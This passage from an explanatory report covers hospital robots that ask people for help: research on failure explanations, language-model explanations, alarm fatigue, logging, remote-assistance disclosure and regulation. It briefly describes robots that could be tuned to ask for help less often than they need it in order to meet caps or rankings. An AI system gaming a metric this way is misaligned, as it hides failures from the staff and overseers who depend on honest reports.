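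The simplest explanation stated only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." Others added the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. People who got a reason improved more at identifying causes than people who got only the failed action or no explanation. They also improved more at suggesting remedies than people who got no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend giving both the reason and the last completed step, which helped most when the cause wasn't visible in the scene.

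The evidence for adding the last step is weaker than the evidence for including a reason, because each group had only 13 to 15 people. The participants also never had to fix a robot, let alone while a patient waited.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared explanations before and after a failure. In their videos, a robot tried to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. One version of the robot reported only "I could not complete my task." A reactive version waited until an action failed and then named that action. A proactive version continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the bin was still in the same place, and explained the problem as soon as one of them proved false. The 186 participants each watched three videos and chose the cause of each failure from a list:

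| Actual cause | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% correct | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, the reactive robot explained that it couldn't pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one. This was true, but 52 per cent of people concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect. With no explanation, only 5 per cent thought so. Someone with that belief might clean the camera instead of refilling the bin.

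LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive explanations, and participants rated the timing of these explanations as better. But the proactive robot gave a more specific cause as well as an earlier warning, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The specific cause is the more likely reason for the better diagnoses. An early warning has a different benefit in a hospital. If the robot checks the lifts before it leaves the ward and finds they aren't running, the nurse can take the tube back while she is still next to the robot.

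A useful message can be short. "The bin is empty" is shorter and more useful than the reactive robot's message. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, compared short and detailed explanations with 85 participants, and their preliminary results suggest that a short one is enough.

### When the listener doesn't know the words

The same message can work for one person and fail for another. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online game with 240 participants. Some wrote requests on a robot's behalf, and others read them and tried to drive the robot, connect its parts, fetch an object, or find the robot and repair it. "Expert" readers had labels or instructions that "novices" lacked, and nobody could ask questions.

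Across all trials, experts succeeded 76 per cent of the time and novices 48 per cent. On the 321 requests that both groups tried, which give a fairer comparison, the rates were 77 and 60 per cent. The gap was widest when people had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak", because novices had no way to discover which part a name referred to. Novices did better when the request also described a part's colour or shape. The gap was narrowest for fetching an object, since novices could learn the room names as they explored.

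For a nurse, "wipe the black disc on the front" is therefore better than "clean the lidar". Writers can easily forget to describe parts this plainly. Those in the game knew what their listeners might lack, but their requests still did not fully make up for it. Most participants who reported their field worked in or studied computing, engineering or robotics, so hospital staff might struggle more with technical terms.

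Ekpo and colleagues also adapt a method that chooses a request by predicting what a listener will do. Its simplest version always uses "Help me." The next version picks words that match the action the robot needs, such as "Hold the lift door." The most advanced also estimates how a listener will interpret the words. If two lifts are open, it should choose "Hold the left-hand lift door", because the shorter request is ambiguous. For a hospital robot, the estimated interpretation should depend on who is listening, since a porter may understand a term that a visitor doesn't.

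### Can a language model write the explanation?

Writing a clear request is a separate job from working out what went wrong. Ekpo and colleagues tested the writing. They gave three language models the same facts that the human writers had and tried the 24 resulting requests on 70 people. Experts succeeded in 74 per cent of trials and novices in 57.5 per cent.

In all four tasks, novices did better with the models' requests than with the human-written ones overall. But novices succeeded with 60 per cent of the human-written requests in the matched set, so the models' advantage depends on which human requests are included in the comparison. The two experiments also used separately recruited groups of people. The fairest conclusion is that the models wrote about as well as people did when someone else supplied the facts.

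A real robot has to get those facts from its sensors. REFLECT, a 2023 system by Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song, turns images, sounds and the robot's own measurements into a written record of events. A language model checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal, finds the first one it missed and looks for a cause in the events around it. Human judges accepted more than four-fifths of REFLECT's explanations for 100 simulated failures, but only about three-quarters for 30 real ones.

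Newer models may do better, but three-quarters accuracy would be too low for a robot that reports ten failures a day, since two or three of its explanations would be wrong. Das and colleagues had a similar problem with a much smaller text generator. After training in a simulated kitchen, it produced exactly the right sentence 82 per cent of the time in a simulated office. Some of its errors would have sent a helper to fix the wrong thing, for example by blaming a distant object for a fault in the robot's controller.

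People who read this generator's explanations diagnosed failures about as well as those who read hand-written ones. However, Das and colleagues trained ten versions and chose the one that did best on the office scenes they then showed participants. The experiment also had only 41 people in three groups, so it could have missed a real difference.

A language model can summarise a robot's record perfectly and still write a false account, because the record may be wrong, as with the failed grasps that Yu and Qiu's policies treated as successful. A delivery robot that gets out of the lift on the second floor but records that it is on the first might report, "I have reached the laboratory, but nobody is at the counter." That report is clear and plausible, but it would send a technician to the wrong floor.

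Giving the model more of the robot's own data solves only part of this problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) bases explanations on the robot's model of the objects around it and of its own abilities. These explanations can help when the person has misunderstood the situation, but not when the robot's model is wrong.

A robot can also calculate the cause of a failure and use the language model only to word the explanation, if at all. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses a Bayesian network, a map of how some variables affect the probability of others. If a robot fails to stack two cubes, it should be able to explain that it dropped the upper one too far to the left. The method can also estimate how likely a planned action is to fail. However, the network can identify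 only causes that are among its variables, so it may give the wrong cause for a new kind of failure.

Fixed sentences with a few blanks are probably the safest choice for the delivery robot. Software can fill in the place, the load and the deadline from checked data, and enter "unknown" for the cause when the evidence is weak. A remote operator should also get the camera image, because it may contradict the text.

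*Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024) studied how 74 people responded to contradictions in a robot's explanation of its failure. In one case, the robot said that it couldn't find a television while its own image had a box drawn around one. Agreement between the speech, image and written plan affected how correct and sufficient people thought the explanation was. The paper's breakdown of the answers doesn't match its overall test result, so it isn't clear how much harm contradictions did compared with unrelated information. A visible contradiction is still better for an operator than a consistent but false account, because it gives the operator a reason to check before acting.

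### Alarms that staff stop hearing

A robot's request for help reaches people who already receive many other alerts. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days and counted an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false. A nurse with two beds would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about one every four minutes.

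At the Badalona rate, a delivery robot would add only about ten requests a day to this. The greater risk is that staff treat its requests like the other alarms. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that they responded more slowly when they had recently had more alarms that needed no action. False alarms from other equipment could therefore delay an urgent blood sample that the robot is carrying.

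Honig and Oron-Gilad warn that people can stop noticing a signal after long exposure. Hospitals can reduce this risk by sending routine requests silently to one person's phone and keeping sound for urgent loads. The robot should also turn off its warning light once someone accepts the request.

### Messages and pictures that reveal too much

Anyone passing a robot in a corridor can read its screen. Honig and Oron-Gilad point out that public error messages can embarrass people, for example when a robot reports that it can't track someone's legs because they are wider or narrower than it expects. A delivery robot could reveal something more serious if it displayed a patient's name and the test a doctor had ordered. "Blood sample, due 10:40" is enough for the corridor, and the nurse can get the sample number on her phone.

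Camera views are harder to limit, because the remote operator needs to look around before moving the robot. The picture may include a patient on a trolley or a name on a whiteboard. When hospitals share patient information for purposes other than treatment, US privacy rules generally require them to share only what is needed, which is a good principle for robot cameras anywhere. Software could blur faces and text but leave bodies visible so that the operator can avoid people. But blurring might hide which way someone is looking or a label the operator has to read. The robot could start with a blurred view and let the operator reveal one area if necessary. The hospital should decide separately whether to keep the pictures.

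### Trust after a failure

A good explanation can make people trust a robot more even if the robot performs no better. The robot failed in all of LeMasurier and colleagues' videos, yet average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 without an explanation, 4.08 with the reactive explanation and 4.47 with the proactive one.

Some of that increase may be deserved, because a robot that can identify its own problem is easier to work with than one that just stops. But the trust score included ratings of how reliable and competent the robot was at its task, which it didn't complete in any version. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest using proactive systems to encourage people to adopt robots. For a hospital, a better aim is for nurses to trust the robot with the deliveries it does well and not with the others.

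Apologies don't seem to make up for repeated failures. In a study reported in 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None of these fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was, and denials worked worst. This is reassuring, because an apology that restored trust would encourage people to rely on a robot that kept failing.

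People's stated trust in a robot can also differ from how they act. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe another study in which people rated a robot as less trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but were no less willing to follow its instructions, even unusual ones. A nurse might likewise take whichever tube the robot tells her to, so the message should include the sample number and ask her to check it against the label.

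The message could also include the robot's record, such as "This robot needed help at these lifts on 6 of its last 40 trips." Unlike an apology, this would help a nurse decide whether to give the robot the next urgent sample.

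## What should be recorded and disclosed afterwards?

A robot can show a nurse that it needed help on 6 of its last 40 trips only if its software logged all 40. The log matters even more after an accident, when someone outside the company has to work out whether the robot, its remote operator or the network caused the harm. Driverless-vehicle companies already record much of what an investigator would need, but they don't publish how often people help their vehicles. A hospital has more leverage with a robot supplier because it can refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier discloses how often people help its robots.

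### A record that an outsider can follow

Suppose a remote operator drives the delivery robot out of a lift and it knocks a visitor over. The operator remembers an empty lobby. The visitor may have been out of view, the video may have frozen, or the operator may have looked at the wrong camera. To tell these apart, an investigator needs at least the following:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
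| Sensor data and motor commands | Where the visitor was when the wheels began to turn |
| Versions of the software, policy and settings | Whether an update had changed the robot since its last test |
| The robot's confidence and its threshold for asking | Whether it asked too late |
| The request, with its wording and time | Whether a person could have answered it |
| Who accepted, and when | How long the robot waited and how long the operator looked |
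| The images on the operator's screen | Whether the visitor was visible |
| The order, and any safety function the operator overrode | Whether the robot could have braked by itself |
| What the robot did, until it resumed work alone | Whether it followed the order |

All of these need a common clock. For example, the robot's camera might capture the visitor at 10:15:04 and the operator might press "forward" at 10:15:05. If the operator's console is two seconds slow, it will log the press at 10:15:03, and the combined log will wrongly show the operator acting before the visitor came into view.

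The operator's screen needs its own recording because the robot's cameras may have captured frames that never reached the operator. In the Austin school-bus case, a recording of what the human agent saw would help to show whether the wrong answer came from a poor image or a mistake in judgment.

The recording also has to start early enough. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) describes a US rule that requires event recorders in cars to save the 20 seconds before a crash instead of 5, and to take ten samples a second instead of two. After manufacturers objected, the road-safety regulator NHTSA decided to phase the rule in between September 2028 and September 2031. Twenty seconds would cover the robot's last movements in the lobby, but not the missed lifts that led it to ask for help.

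Silent failures are even harder to record, because nothing prompts the robot to save the data. If the laboratory discovers a lost tube the next day, the recording must still exist. Four cameras each producing two megabits a second fill about 50 gigabytes in a 14-hour day, or 1.5 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on an ordinary disk. Privacy is the bigger obstacle to keeping a month of video from hospital corridors. A hospital could keep times, commands and software versions for years, and delete the video after 30 days unless someone reports a problem.

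### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that this record would be essential for finding out how a robot had caused an accident and who was responsible. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for the data that social robots should record.

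Flight recorders are useful partly because independent investigators have the legal right to read them. There is seldom an equivalent of the NTSB for hospital robots, so if only the maker can read a robot's recordings, the hospital has to trust the maker's account.

A black box also can't fully explain a neural network's decision. It can store the input images and the resulting motion, but there may be no step in between that a person would recognise as a reason. An investigator can instead replay the recorded images through the same version of the policy, changing one thing at a time to see when the decision changes. This requires the maker to keep every version it has released. If the policy picks at random between plans, the box also has to store the random numbers the policy used.

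The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 sets transparency requirements from level 0 (none) to level 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers and auditors, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, level 1 requires the kind of information found in a manual. At level 3, a user can ask the robot to explain what it has just done, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

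Grading each group separately is sensible because a robot that gives nurses clear explanations may keep no record that an investigator can use. With separate grades, "complies with IEEE 7001" is too vague for a contract, which should name a level for each group. A high level isn't evidence of reliability, since a robot could fail often and still explain every failure.

### The Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In his letter to Waymo, which his office published, he complained that driverless-car companies had given the public little information about the people who help their cars.

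In one question, the seven companies were asked how often remote sessions occurred, for example per mile or per trip, and what share changed the vehicle's driving plan. None disclosed the frequency, according to the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Replying for the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* only that the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its approach. The other six companies, whose replies are in the same file, gave various reasons for not disclosing it, or none.

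May Mobility claimed confidentiality and argued that its rate changes constantly and that, without a standard definition, companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo called the number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its software drives, and said the requested data was a trade secret. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. Tesla left the question out of its reply and referred to trade secrets in general terms. Zoox described its process but didn't give a number.

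Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars got better at driving round obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Suppose that there were 100 interactions per 1,000 trips in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. The total would now be about 11 if the other 10 stayed the same, and about 106 if they rose to 100.

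The lack of a common definition is a good reason not to rank the companies, as California's disengagement counts showed, but each company could still publish its own definition and trend. Waymo objected that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but Markey had partly addressed this by asking separately for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan.

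Waymo's claim that the number isn't material also seems inconsistent with the rest of its letter, where the company cites a falling rate of requests per mile as evidence that its software is improving. Nobody outside Waymo can check that without knowing the rate.

Confidentiality is a stronger argument against disclosure. A competitor could use a detailed breakdown by city and time of day to estimate Waymo's costs and find its weak spots. An annual average would reveal much less, especially as Waymo has already disclosed how many agents are on duty and how many rides it provides. A company could also give the details to a regulator in confidence. Nuro's security concern is a convincing reason for keeping its network design secret, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use an average number of requests per trip.

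Markey's office makes two arguments for disclosure. The first is that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, so the public should know how much help their cars get. This argument is persuasive as long as the figures separate the kinds of help, since Waymo's agents also check whether a car is clean. The second is that the frequency of help is critical to understanding safety risks. This argument is weaker, because a car that requests help twice as often may be more cautious. If newspapers ranked companies by requests per mile, engineers could improve their company's rank by making its cars request less help, even when they need it.

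A useful disclosure would include the number of requests, the number of answers that changed what the vehicle did, the number of wrong answers the company later found, and any harm that followed. The companies probably already have most of this information. Waymo told Markey it logs every interaction, and Zoox told him it records all of its agents' inputs. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens its remote assistance software, and it links the session to that person.

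Once a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data that it streamed to its agents. It does record the agents' screens, and these recordings may be better evidence of what an agent saw, but an investigator would have to ask for them before the company deletes them.

### What happened to the promised bill

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for operators' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate. Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill yet.

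The promised bill is separate from the AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 29 January, before the inquiry began. The Act would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries. Counting stoppages would help reveal events like the San Francisco power cut, but could miss cases where a car received remote advice without getting stuck.

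Other bills deal with where remote helpers work or how crashes are recorded. A House transport bill would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of crashes and quarterly mileage, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). When its sponsor tried to add it to another bill in May, committee members said the wording needed more work, according to Venable.

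### What US law makes companies report

Most US reporting rules apply when there is an injury, a crash or a broken product, so a robot that needs a person to rescue it ten times a day may not trigger any of them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report when its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again, and it usually has 30 days to make either report. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

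A delivery robot is probably not a medical device, so these duties wouldn't apply. The legal test is mainly whether the maker intends the product for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and a locked cabinet that moves supplies around a building isn't meant for that. Carrying blood samples probably doesn't change the answer, but a maker that advertised the robot as protecting samples for diagnosis would have a weaker argument that it isn't a device. Surgical robots and powered wheelchairs are devices. The patrol robot in Badalona might also be one if a company sold it in the United States, because the FDA already treats alarms that sound when a patient leaves bed as devices.

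If a robot injures a nurse, workplace law applies whether or not the robot is a medical device. Her employer generally has to report a death within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours. The employer would not have to make either report if the robot wedged her into the corner of a lift without hurting her.

For automated vehicles, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that happen while the automated system is driving or shortly after it stops driving. They have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report many minor ones monthly. They may ask NHTSA to keep crash descriptions confidential, though Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they don't. The main gap is that the order doesn't cover illegal or dangerous acts without a collision, such as illegally passing a school bus.

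California now requires companies to report more about cars in commercial service, but it no longer collects disengagement counts. Its Department of Motor Vehicles released new rules on 28 April 2026. Venable writes that new data reporting for testing began on 26 August, and that companies must also report on their commercial service each quarter. In its 2025 draft, the department asked for data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A count of immobilised vehicles would show when help failed or came too late, but not how often it worked.

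The rules on remote operators have also become stricter. Sarah Boot, an industry lobbyist, said in World Journal's *加州法案擬管制自駕計程車「出事須有人到場」業者稱形同遭禁* that since 1 July companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and move a vehicle within two minutes of an instruction, or risk being reported to the department. Nuro told Markey that the department also reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

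Another state law, SB 1246, completed its passage on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Most California laws signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next, unless they set another date. An early version of the bill would have required one person for every three cars and a trained worker at the scene within ten minutes. The version sent to the governor required remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

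Waymo's staff in the Philippines are remote assistants, who advise rather than drive, so a rule that covers only remote drivers would let them stay there. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) shows that the June version also placed duties on remote assistants, but a company would need to check the final text to see which of these duties remain.

### What European law and ISO standards ask for

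Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer has to be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it in a safe state. By this standard, an emergency button that leaves a robot blocking a fire door would be a poor design. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

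Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for high-risk systems that can withstand errors and faults, for example through backups. These systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Those organisations must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. A hospital that relied on passing nurses to rescue its robots would struggle to meet that requirement.

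None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Act as the EU first adopted it, a robot fell into the second group if AI was part of its safety system and product law required an outside body to assess the robot. A delivery robot that relied on a conventional laser scanner to avoid people might therefore not have been in that group. A hospital should ask its supplier how the 2026 amendments treat machinery before relying on Article 14.

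The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need a response.

The regulation requires two sets of records, both meant for national authorities that want to check compliance. Makers have to enable a log of safety software versions and "interventions" for five years after each upload. An intervention here is a change to the machine's software or settings, so a porter freeing a wheel doesn't count. For some systems that rely on software for safety, the machine must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. A hospital that wants to see any of these records still needs its own agreement with the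 maker.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 13482 (2014) covers the safety of personal care robots, including ones that fetch things or carry people. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly, so a contract should name the edition. Suppliers of larger hospital carts may instead follow ISO 3691-4, which was written for driverless industrial trucks. ISO 31101 (2023) covers how an organisation that provides a robot service should manage safety throughout the operation. It is especially relevant to hospitals because the organisation decides who responds when a robot gets stuck.

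### Terms for a hospital contract

A hospital can use its contract to obtain the information that a senator requested by letter but didn't get. The contract should define its terms first, because every later figure depends on them. It can reuse the earlier metrics for the blood-sample robot, so that unrequested help also counts as an intervention. A delivery should count as complete only when the right person has received the right item in time.

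The supplier should send the hospital a full list of interventions each month, including those its remote operators handled without anyone on the ward noticing. After an accident or a lost sample, the supplier should send the raw records within a day, in a format the hospital can read without the supplier's software. The contract should let the hospital show these records to an independent investigator and share its monthly figures with other hospitals. These duties should also bind any company that buys the supplier, as Serve Robotics bought Diligent.

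The contract could cap the staff time each robot uses and require the supplier to refund the hospital for any excess. In the earlier break-even example, the hospital lost money on a robot that used more than 47 minutes of staff time a day. The cap could be 30 minutes a day, with a refund of $1 for each minute above it. If the robot needed ten eight-minute rescues a day, the supplier would refund $50, and the hospital would gain $17 a day instead of losing $33. To avoid timing every rescue, the two sides could agree to count each one as eight minutes and check a sample twice a year.

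A supplier could meet the cap by making the robot ask for help less often, even when it needs it. The contract therefore also needs to limit late samples and silent failures, and the hospital should check both against the laboratory's own records. The contract should require notice before each software update, and a new trial period if the update changes how the robot moves or asks for help.

The hospital should be able to suspend the robots immediately after a serious injury, without paying for the days they are idle. It should also be able to withdraw from the contract without a penalty if staff time exceeds the cap in any three months of a year, or if late or lost samples exceed the agreed limits. The supplier would then collect the robots, remove any devices it had fitted to doors and give the hospital a complete copy of the logs, which the hospital could use to choose routes for testing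 the next robot.
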